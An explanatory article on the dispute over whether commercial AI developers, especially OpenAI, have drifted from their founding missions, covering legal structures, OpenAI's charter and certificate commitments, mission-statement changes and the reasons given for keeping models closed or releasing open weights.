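# Closed AI models, profit and founding charters: the dispute over whether commercial AI developers have drifted from their missions

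## What are closed frontier models, founding charters and mission drift?

Several companies that build the most capable AI systems say they exist to benefit humanity. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a for-profit company with a public benefit written into its legal purpose. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also describes its mission as serving humanity. All three compete for paying customers, need enormous amounts of capital, and keep the workings of their best models private. Critics say commerce has displaced the companies' original purpose, while the companies say their commercial work is how they pursue it.

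The dispute is partly about frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and partly about founding charters, a loose name for the documents in which a developer states its purpose. (OpenAI also has one particular document called the Charter, a statement of operating principles that it published in April 2018.)

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

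A language model is a design plus a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model performs well on its data. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access through an app or a programming interface. Claude Fable 5.2 is the leading example. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked it first among proprietary models on 3 December 2026, with a score of 368 on an index designed to compare models over time.

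Outsiders can question a closed model and study its answers, but they cannot inspect its internal computations or its training data. They also have to take the developer's word that the model they tested last month is the one running today.

With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Outsiders can then run the model themselves, inspect its internals, retrain it, and repeat a test on a copy that the developer can't alter, but they usually can't establish what went into it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the release let others deploy the model independently. Kimi scored 337 on Raschka's index, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. Raschka counts from public releases, so the closed developers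 may have had equally strong models in private for longer.

An open-source model closes most of that gap. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI. It requires developers to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers can withhold data they cannot share, as long as they describe it completely. A current example is Olmicro, a family of five small models from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) announced the release of the models with their training data, code and 1,707 checkpoints, or snapshots of the models taken during training.

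Everyday usage is looser than this. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls Kimi K3.1 Pro "open-source" and explains that, for AI, the term mainly means open weights. Very few models meet the stricter standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the definition asks for.

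Missing training data makes a developer's claims harder to check. A model can score well on a test because it saw the questions during training, and outsiders can rarely tell from the weights alone whether it did. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes a study in which Arb Research and several universities used the training data and checkpoints of an earlier Ai2 model, Olmo 3, to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate apparent progress. Ai2 has an obvious interest in showing that full openness is valuable, but it's hard to see how anyone could have run that study on a closed model. However, the models that outsiders can check most thoroughly are also the least capable. The largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion parameters, while Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts Kimi in the three-trillion class, roughly a thousand times bigger.

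Even when a developer makes a model fully open, the published weights and data are evidence only about that model. They don't show why a board approved its release or what else the developer has built but not released.

### Legal forms, and who can sue

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board. Directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, who enforce those duties by voting and suing. Most AI developers choose this form. Idris found in *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure* that only 4 of 96 American AI startups had adopted a legal form that puts public interest ahead of obligations to shareholders.

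A charity has no shareholders, and the law forbids it to distribute its surplus to private owners. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026) credits this rule with protecting a long-term mission under financial pressure. A charity's directors owe their duties to its purposes. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties, and donors cannot, according to a *Harvard Law Review* chapter, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025). The attorney general acts for the charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

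California, where OpenAI operates and holds assets, also gives its attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, under *Government Code section 12598*. But *Corporations Code section 5142* has a longer list of possible plaintiffs, which includes the charity's officers and anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets. The California Supreme Court's *Turner v. Victoria* explains that the state should not be the only enforcer because the need for enforcement is greater than an attorney general can meet. The opinion also warns that if plaintiffs lost the right to sue when they left office, directors accused of wrongdoing could end a lawsuit by voting the plaintiff out.

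A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates the company and states its purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. The enforcement provisions are much less demanding. Directors owe members of the public no duty on account of the named benefit. A balancing decision satisfies the directors' duty if it is informed, disinterested, and not one that every person of sound judgment would reject. Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance, though in a listed company $2 million worth is enough even if it is less than 2%.

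OpenAI's for-profit arm has been a PBC since October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* values the 26% stake held by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, at about $130 billion, which implies that the company is worth about $500 billion. An investor would therefore need roughly $10 billion of stock to meet the threshold for bringing a claim while the company is private, but only $2 million after a stock market listing. In both cases the plaintiff must be a shareholder, and shareholders will seldom sue a company for making too much profit.

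A company can also give up benefit corporation status. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reports that Elon Musk's xAI became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in April 2023 and dropped the status in May 2024. xAI kept describing itself in court as a benefit corporation until May 2025.

OpenAI invented the capped-profit structure, which was based on contracts rather than a specific statute. From 2019 to 2025, investors could put money into a for-profit arm controlled by the nonprofit. Their returns were capped, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. Because the nonprofit was in control, directors owed their duties to its charitable purpose. The directors and attorneys general could enforce that purpose, while investors had whatever rights their contracts gave them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculates that a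 cap of 100 times Microsoft's $13 billion investment would limit the company's returns only after they reached $1.3 trillion.

In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees manage it badly. A purpose trust has an aim but no beneficiaries, so someone else must have the right to sue. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, is a purpose trust. Anthropic's legal advisers say that the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of its shareholders can enforce it.

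### Three kinds of founding document

A charity's certificate of incorporation is legally binding. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, calls a nonprofit's purpose a binding commitment to the public. A charity needs a court's approval, with the attorney general taking part, to change the purpose of assets it already holds. Under a doctrine called cy pres (roughly, "as near as possible"), the court allows a change only if the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and then directs the assets to a similar purpose. A PBC's certificate is also binding, but through the much weaker mechanisms described above.

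A company's published principles are legally binding only if a contract or agreement adopts them. OpenAI's Charter uses the phrase "fiduciary duty" to humanity, a term from trust law, but posting it on a website does not create a legal duty. An agreement adopted the Charter's principles in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. One of Delaware's conditions was that the new PBC use those principles in carrying out its mission. This gives the Charter more force than it had on its own, although a promise to use principles leaves more room for interpretation than a promise to do a specific thing.

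Founders and executives also made statements to donors, recruits, legislators and regulators. These statements usually aren't binding by themselves, but they are evidence of what the founders intended and what other people relied on. For instance, OpenAI (2025) wrote in a letter to California's attorney general that its founders had chosen a charity because they believed it was the most effective vehicle for the mission. This describes the charity as a means, which leaves room for a different structure later. OpenAI wrote the letter while defending a restructuring, so it is better evidence of the company's position in 2025 than of what the founders thought in 2015.

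### What would count as mission drift

Mission drift is an organisation's gradual move away from the purpose it was set up to serve. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described a version of it in listed companies, which they called amoral drift. A bidder might offer a high price for a clean company, planning to recover the money by polluting. Small shareholders may dislike pollution, but each sells because no single holder's choice will decide the outcome. Directors who foresee this make the company dirtier themselves to keep their jobs. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic built defences against such shareholders but left themselves exposed to employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in future profits.

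Drift is hard to tell from a justified change of means, because a developer can change its legal form, funding and publication policy and still pursue the same end. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this argument in a May 2025 letter, quoted by Lawfare, in which he admitted that in 2015 the founders had no detailed idea of how they would accomplish the mission. Chan Loui, responding to an earlier plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control, argued that some means are part of the purpose. In her view, OpenAI's nonprofit existed to oversee how the company developed artificial general intelligence (AGI, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work), so giving away money from a minority stake would have been a different purpose, however worthy the grants.

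OpenAI removed a reference to safety from its mission statement. Alnoor Ebrahim, in an article carried by The Fletcher School at Tufts University, reads the change as an explicit signal that profit now ranks above safety. OpenAI's explanation, as Fortune (2026) reports it, is that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". The deletion alone is weak evidence for Ebrahim's reading, because the October 2025 terms require the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. His argument that the deletion will make boards harder to hold to account for safety is stronger, because the mission these directors must consult no longer mentions it.

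Rising revenue, a new legal form or a closed model are weak evidence of drift by themselves, since a sincere developer whose mission required a lot of money would show all of them. Decisions where the mission conflicted with profit are more informative, such as whether anyone with authority delayed a profitable release, or whether the company kept, replaced with an equivalent or dropped a safeguard that had become a burden. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, has asked the company when its safety committee halted or delayed a model, what staff that committee has, and how OpenAI would carry out the Charter's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI. These questions are useful because the answers could count against either side, though one favourable answer wouldn't settle much because drift is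 a claim about a pattern over years.

### The developers and the dispute

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) points out how similar the missions of the leading American companies are, despite their different legal structures.

| Developer | Legal form in late 2026 | Stated mission | Is its strongest model closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | "Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Yes |
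| Anthropic | PBC, with a trust that elects most of the board | "Responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" | Yes (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, an ordinary for-profit company | "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | For-profit company | "Advancing Open Intelligence" (the slogan on its Kimi K3.1 Pro announcement) | No, open-weight (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
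| Ai2 | Nonprofit | To see that the benefits of AI are widely shared | No, open-source (Olmo family) |

Meta, which published the weights of its Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024, is an ordinary for-profit company, as are the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

Critics make three complaints about the companies in the first three rows. The broadest is about profit. Lévesque argues that these companies, whatever their structure, end up choosing money when it conflicts with their mission. The second complaint is that the models are closed, so a technology meant for everyone has become something only a few firms can examine. The third is about corporate ties, especially OpenAI's with Microsoft, which held roughly 27% of the for-profit company when the restructuring closed.

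The companies mainly reply that their choices were necessary because frontier AI costs more than donors will give, investors want ordinary shares, and some secrecy keeps dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. They also say that many of their critics are rivals, notably Musk, who helped fund OpenAI as a charity and owned a competing AI company when he sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its mission.

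## What did OpenAI's founding documents promise?

OpenAI made its founding promises between 2015 and 2023 in a certificate of incorporation, two announcements, a web page and testimony to the Senate. Only the certificate was binding in its own right. The texts also differ more than the public argument suggests: the 2015 certificate contains a hedged promise about open source and nothing about safety, and most of OpenAI's detailed safety promises date from the 2018 Charter.

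### The certificate and announcement of 2015

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015, and its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry includes a copy. The certificate gives the corporation's specific purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. It adds that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". "Will seek to" makes this a promise of effort, and "when applicable" leaves someone, presumably the board, to decide when open-sourcing applies. A plaintiff would struggle to show that keeping any one model closed broke this promise, though a board that never considered releasing anything would be harder to defend.

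The ban on private gain is much firmer. The corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person", its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes, and no part of its income or assets may benefit a director, officer or other private person. If it dissolves, any assets left after paying its debts must go to another charity or to a government. However, these rules cover the charity's own property and don't mention subsidiaries. OpenAI later raised money from investors through a subsidiary.

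The certificate doesn't mention AGI either, although people now tend to read it as if it did. In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI said its one mission since December 2015 had been to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the 2015 incorporation in similar terms. That wording appears instead in the 2018 Charter and in an amended certificate of 23 April 2020, which Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter opposing the restructuring, cites. OpenAI's original bylaws made the directors its only members and gave members a vote on amendments. The directors could therefore vote to reword the purpose that bound them, subject to the courts and the attorney general.

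In its launch announcement on 11 December, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". As a nonprofit, it aimed to build "value for everyone rather than shareholders". It said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish, and that it would share its patents, "if any", with the world. A donor could cite these lines as evidence of what a gift was for.

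The announcement also said that funders had committed $1 billion, which supported its promise of financial independence. Most of that money never came. According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

The word "safely" has since been removed from the announcement on OpenAI's website. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted the original press release, in which OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's site a day later. The page now reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It's unclear when or why OpenAI made the change. The removal doesn't help the company, since "safely" is its earliest published limit on sharing. It also shows that OpenAI's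 website is not a reliable record of what the company promised.

### The email about becoming less open

On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman about an article on "hard takeoff", a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable. He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and said "it's totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup".

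OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk had sued, and reads it as proof that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". Fortune (2024) reports that Musk's complaint accused OpenAI of becoming a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. The email is a good answer to the "closed-source" accusation, but it has no bearing on the "subsidiary" one because nobody in the exchange was discussing a corporate partner.

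OpenAI's post also cut Sutskever's sentence short. CMSWire prints the rest, where he called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". CMSWire concludes that open-sourcing was mostly a recruiting ploy and inconsistent with the founding document. "Ploy" seems too strong, since Sutskever's reason for becoming less open later was safety, and he may well have held both views sincerely. Still, the missing words show him treating openness as a tactic while OpenAI was publicly presenting it as part of its purpose.

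OpenAI made a stronger promise to regulators than the one in the email. It told the Internal Revenue Service in 2016 that regularly sharing research with the public "is central to the mission of OpenAI", according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It also promised to share software under open-source licences, but said it intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property. OpenAI applied for tax exemption on 1 September 2016, eight months after the email. The email and the application are compatible if Sutskever meant a distant future and the application described current practice, but an official reading the application would not have learned that the founders expected to share less over time.

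OpenAI published the safety exception to openness fairly early. On an undated "About" page from when it had 60 full-time staff, it said it would "not keep information private for private benefit", but that in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. This is the clearest rule on secrecy in any of the early texts, and it depends on motive, since OpenAI may keep secrets for safety but not for gain. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether OpenAI was following the rule, because a company with both motives can always cite safety.

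The email may matter most for interpreting the certificate. Not For Private Gain's letter explains that Delaware courts follow the plain meaning of a certificate and consider outside evidence only if the wording is ambiguous. "When applicable" is probably ambiguous, so an email about when to stop sharing could help OpenAI on that phrase. It's much harder to call "not organized for the private gain of any person" ambiguous.

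### The Charter, clause by clause

The same letter quotes Altman as saying in 2018 that OpenAI had published the Charter so that the public would hold the organisation accountable.

In the opening paragraph of its charter, OpenAI wrote that it would try to build safe and beneficial AGI directly, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. OpenAI could therefore, in principle, fulfill its mission even if another developer built AGI first.

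In the Charter's section on "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The word "unduly" leaves a lot to judgement. OpenAI also wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." It expected to need "substantial resources", and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. OpenAI therefore anticipated heavy fundraising almost a year before it announced its capped-profit company. A company could raise billions of dollars without departing from this text, but a decision that favoured investors at the public's expense would be much harder to reconcile with it.

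Under "Long-term safety", OpenAI committed to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to promoting that research across the field. It said it worried that the late stages of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. In the stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, and a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

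A rival laboratory with a 60% chance of building AGI within two years would satisfy the example trigger. But OpenAI would still have to accept that estimate, judge the rival to be value-aligned, and agree that the rival was ahead, and it would have a large financial interest in each judgement. The clause also restrains OpenAI only when OpenAI believes it is behind.

The trigger also depends on what counts as AGI, which the Charter defines by economically valuable work. Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. That looks like a lower bar than the Charter's, so a rival could be within two years of meeting Altman's definition but much further from meeting the Charter's. In early 2025 Altman predicted that somebody would probably develop AGI during the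 current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. On that forecast, some project will probably be within two years of AGI by January 2027 at the latest. *Not For Private Gain* asked the attorneys general to find out whether OpenAI regards the other frontier companies as not aligned with its mission, because the clause would depend on that judgement.

By contrast, the Charter's "Technical leadership" principle gives OpenAI its best textual argument for raising capital. To deal effectively with AGI's impact, OpenAI wrote, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. Staying at the cutting edge is expensive. Not For Private Gain answers that the Charter makes building AGI subordinate to a good outcome for humanity. The text supports this, since it justifies leadership only as a means of achieving the mission.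 But it gives no guidance on how much else OpenAI may sacrifice to stay ahead.

Finally, under "Cooperative orientation", OpenAI promised to work with other institutions and to provide public goods. In 2018 those included publishing most of its research, but OpenAI expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. A drop in publications therefore doesn't by itself breach the Charter. But the forecast doesn't cover cutting back to keep competitors from copying a product, and withholding safety research for that reason would be a fairly clear breach.

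OpenAI promised both openness and safety. These can conflict, because a published method is as useful to an attacker as to an outside safety researcher. Where the early public texts address this conflict, they favour safety. None of them puts profit ahead of the mission.

### The safeguards of 2019 and the Senate testimony

In March 2019 OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, OpenAI LP. OpenAI (2019) said it needed to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and no existing legal structure struck the right balance. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the company, and those directors could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also repeated a version of stop-and-assist, saying it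 was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors received nothing.

These terms gave the Charter legal force, which it had lacked as a web page. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter "always comes first", even at the expense of their financial stake. A later letter, Not For Private Gain, noted that the operating agreement of the company's successor also put the mission above all else. But the signers stood to lose money if OpenAI honoured the Charter, so they had little reason to enforce it. The agreements mainly protected OpenAI from investors who might complain that it had neglected profit.

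In 2019, OpenAI said it could create the most value by working exclusively on new AI technologies and "not commercial products", and hoped to figure out how to make a return only once it had created safe AGI. It introduced this with "Today, we believe", which makes it a description of strategy rather than a promise. OpenAI therefore broke no promise when it later built a business around ChatGPT, but the 2019 text is good evidence of how much its strategy changed.

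Both sides can also cite the announcement's passage on future changes. OpenAI wrote that it might "update our implementation as the world changes", but that it was committed to the mission "legally and personally" however the world evolved. The company can fairly say that it reserved the right to change its structure. Not For Private Gain reads the same passage as OpenAI foreseeing temptation and committing in advance to resist it. They disagree about whether the profit caps and the nonprofit's control were implementation or part of the mission itself, and the 2019 text doesn't settle it.

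Four years later, Altman gave the structure a stronger endorsement. He told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that it "ensures" OpenAI "remains focused on this long-term mission", and listed five provisions:

1. The principal entity is a public charity.
2. The charity fully controls the for-profit business, which operates under profit caps.
3. Directors must act for the mission, and the principal beneficiary is humanity, not investors.
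4. Most directors are independent, and independent directors hold no equity.
5. Binding legal commitments cap profits, and the charity keeps the remaining value.

He added that "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The testimony described safeguards that OpenAI had already set up and could seek to change. By the end of October 2025, the caps and the reservation of AGI were gone, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The nonprofit's control had narrowed, and an independent majority had become a condition of the restructuring agreements.

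The campaign's earlier letter asked what had changed between May 2023 and September 2024 to turn safeguards into obstacles. OpenAI's answer, in a court filing quoted in the letter, was that its competitors could offer investors and staff conventional equity, and that recent investors had insisted on a simpler capital structure. This explains why the safeguards had become a commercial disadvantage, but not why the mission no longer needed them.

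### The mission statements in the tax filings

American charities describe their mission each year on a public tax form. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared OpenAI's nine filings for 2016 to 2024. Her list has six wordings, which makes five changes, though many people have repeated the headline's count of six.

In its 2018 filing, OpenAI dropped a sentence about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". In 2020 it cut "as a whole" from "humanity as a whole". In 2021 it changed its stated aim from helping "the world build safe AI technology" to developing and deploying that technology itself. In 2022 OpenAI wrote that its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". The filing for 2024, released in November 2025, replaced the whole passage with one line about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

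In Gioino's own list, "safely" appears only in the tax filings for 2022 and 2023, though she writes that it was in every earlier filing. All the earlier versions did mention safe AI. The replacement matches wording OpenAI had already used in its 2018 Charter and 2020 certificate. OpenAI explained that it had rephrased the mission and planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI", a phrase from its March 2019 announcement.

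This explains the removal of "safely" reasonably well, but Ebrahim noticed that OpenAI had also deleted the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." OpenAI had kept that phrase on the form through 2023, more than four years after it began taking investors' money. This second deletion seems more revealing, although a defender could say that OpenAI was finally making the form accurate.

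The mission statement on OpenAI's tax form has some legal weight. Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* that the tax authority can use it to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its exemption. But OpenAI's directors must follow the mission in its certificate of incorporation, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) kept that version in place through the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice describes it as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology". This weakens Ebrahim's argument that the boards will be hard to hold to account for safety, because the mission that binds them includes more than the statement on the tax form.

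### Has OpenAI abolished stop-and-assist?

In *Our principles*, published on 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a shift from the Charter's long-term safety concerns towards social and economic questions that AI already raises. Altman's post contains no promise to stop competing with anyone. In the closest passage, he expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding further. That could include a joint pause, but the passage specifies no trigger and doesn't commit OpenAI to helping a rival finish first.

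Altman's post doesn't mention the Charter or announce that OpenAI has dropped the stop-and-assist clause, and the Charter page still carried the full clause two months later, in June 2026. Several reports nevertheless treated the omission as a repeal. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, wrote in a section heading that OpenAI "will no longer step aside".

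The restructuring agreements also make it harder to repeal the Charter quietly. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, the new company "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Neither side can terminate the agreement without the other's written consent, and disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. Not For Private Gain describes the two states' terms on the Charter as a requirement to "adopt" it, and quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called it "one of the key concessions that we got".

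"Adopt" is somewhat stronger than the California text, and the campaign itself says that the clause would have to be in the new company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding on the company, which it isn't. The California agreement also identifies the Charter by its web address, and changes to the Charter are not on the list of events that require 21 days' notice to the attorney general. If OpenAI edited the page, the state would presumably argue that both parties meant the text of October 2025, but the agreement doesn't specify that version.

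OpenAI's newest statement of principles omits stop-and-assist but doesn't withdraw it. Readers have reason to be suspicious. In the same post, Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he didn't explain how the new principles relate to the old ones, even though one sentence could have confirmed or withdrawn the clause.

The main promises stood as follows in late 2026, with the Charter's text as of June.

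| Promise | Qualification in the text | Present status |
|---|---|---|
| Publish research and share patents (2015 announcement) | OpenAI would "strongly encourage" publishing; patents "if any"; the Charter later forecast less publishing on safety and security grounds | Strongest models closed |
| Open-source technology (2015 certificate) | "Will seek to"; "when applicable" | Certificate amended in 2020, with AGI's benefit to humanity as the purpose |
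| No private gain (2015 certificate) | Covers the charity's own property | Still binds the nonprofit; outside investors own shares in the PBC |
| Freedom from the need for financial return (2015 announcement) | None | Absent from the tax filing for 2024 |
| Primary duty to humanity (2018 Charter) | OpenAI expects to need "substantial resources" | Still in the Charter; the PBC's directors must put the mission ahead of profit only on safety and security |
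| Stop-and-assist (2018 Charter) | Only for a "value-aligned" project that is ahead; case-by-case terms; the trigger is an example | Still in the Charter, but missing from the 2026 principles and the PBC's certificate |
| Capped returns (2019 announcement, 2023 testimony) | OpenAI "may update" its structure | Ended in October 2025 |
| Nonprofit control (2019 announcement, 2023 testimony) | OpenAI "may update" its structure | Continues in a narrower form |
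| Majority-independent board (2023 testimony) | None | Now a condition of the restructuring agreements; the PBC's board judges who is independent |
| AGI reserved for the nonprofit to govern (2023 testimony) | None | Ended in October 2025 |

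## Is keeping a model closed a safety measure or a business choice?

OpenAI forecast in its Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. It has since published less, but has rarely given safety as its only reason. When it returned to releasing model weights in 2025, it was under pressure from Chinese competitors.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before lapsing into nonsense, and held back the full version because it feared malicious use. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports that many academic researchers called the danger overblown, some people suspected a publicity stunt, and one AI publication wrote an open letter asking OpenAI to release the model. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published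 the full one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 looks like a real safety decision. The company named a worry, waited to see whether it came true, and released the model when it didn't. It also had no product built on GPT-2 whose sales the delay could protect.

OpenAI has since disowned some of that caution. In early 2025 it wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it was preparing for AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. According to Nolan, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research who had been closely involved in the release, said that none of the caution rested on that assumption and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for it. He thought the company was setting up a burden of proof under which only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger would stop it from releasing models. In his April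 2026 principles, Altman wrote of GPT-2, "Obviously in retrospect that was a misplaced worry". He added that it had led OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing successive systems and learning from how people use them.

Altman is probably right about GPT-2 itself. That doesn't make the caution a mistake, since nobody could be sure in February 2019 and a nine-month delay did little harm. But it weakens the argument for trusting developers' private judgements of danger, because OpenAI now says its first prominent judgement was wrong.

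When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and charged customers to use the model over the internet. It gave three reasons: the revenue would fund its research, most developers couldn't afford to run such a large model themselves, and it could cut off customers who misused a service but couldn't take back a published model. The third reason is still the main safety argument for keeping models closed. A few months later, OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence, which let Microsoft build GPT-3 itself into its products while everyone else used the service. A safety policy might limit a model to a few partners with good security, but it's harder to explain on safety grounds why OpenAI chose only one partner, and why that partner was a major investor.

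In October 2022 Altman proposed an open release for competitive reasons. In an email to OpenAI's board, which became public through Musk's lawsuit, he said he wanted to publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware "before Stability or someone else does" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Stability AI was a start-up that published its models' weights. Altman expected the release to discourage others from publishing similarly powerful models and to make it harder for new efforts to get funding.

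This email suggests that by late 2022 OpenAI's chief executive considered a model of GPT-3's ability safe enough to give away, so safety was no longer a good reason for keeping GPT-3 closed. But it's also evidence that a company may publish weights to hurt its rivals, so an open release doesn't prove that the company is acting for the public good. OpenAI didn't publish another open-weight language model for almost three years after the email.

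OpenAI left the model's size, architecture, hardware, training method and data out of its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications." Sutskever told The Verge that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, though he expected this to change. OpenAI did publish a long account of the model's risks, including tests by outside experts.

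### The return to open weights

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model with open weights. Within two weeks, when a participant in a Reddit question session asked whether OpenAI would publish weights too, Altman replied that he thought OpenAI had "been on the wrong side of history here" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that some colleagues disagreed and that a new open-source strategy wasn't the company's highest priority. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025) connected the remark to the shock of DeepSeek's success. Two months later Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, gave customer demand as a reason for open weights, saying that start-ups and developers wanted to customise models, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025).

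OpenAI then postponed the models indefinitely in July 2025 over security concerns, despite competition from China, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. Before publishing, OpenAI retrained the larger model for dangerous uses to see how much harm a malicious user could do with it, and judged that the result stayed below its threshold for high risk. This is the right kind of test for open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August, and Altman told Fortune (2025) that he wanted "to get AI into the hands of the most people possible".

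However, OpenAI kept its best model closed. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gives gpt-oss-120b a score of 141 on its index of general capability. GPT-5, which OpenAI released as a closed model two days later, scores 150. The open model is closer to o3-mini, a small closed model from January 2025 that scores 142, so OpenAI gave away roughly the capability it had started selling six months earlier. Either caution about safety or a wish to protect sales would explain this choice.

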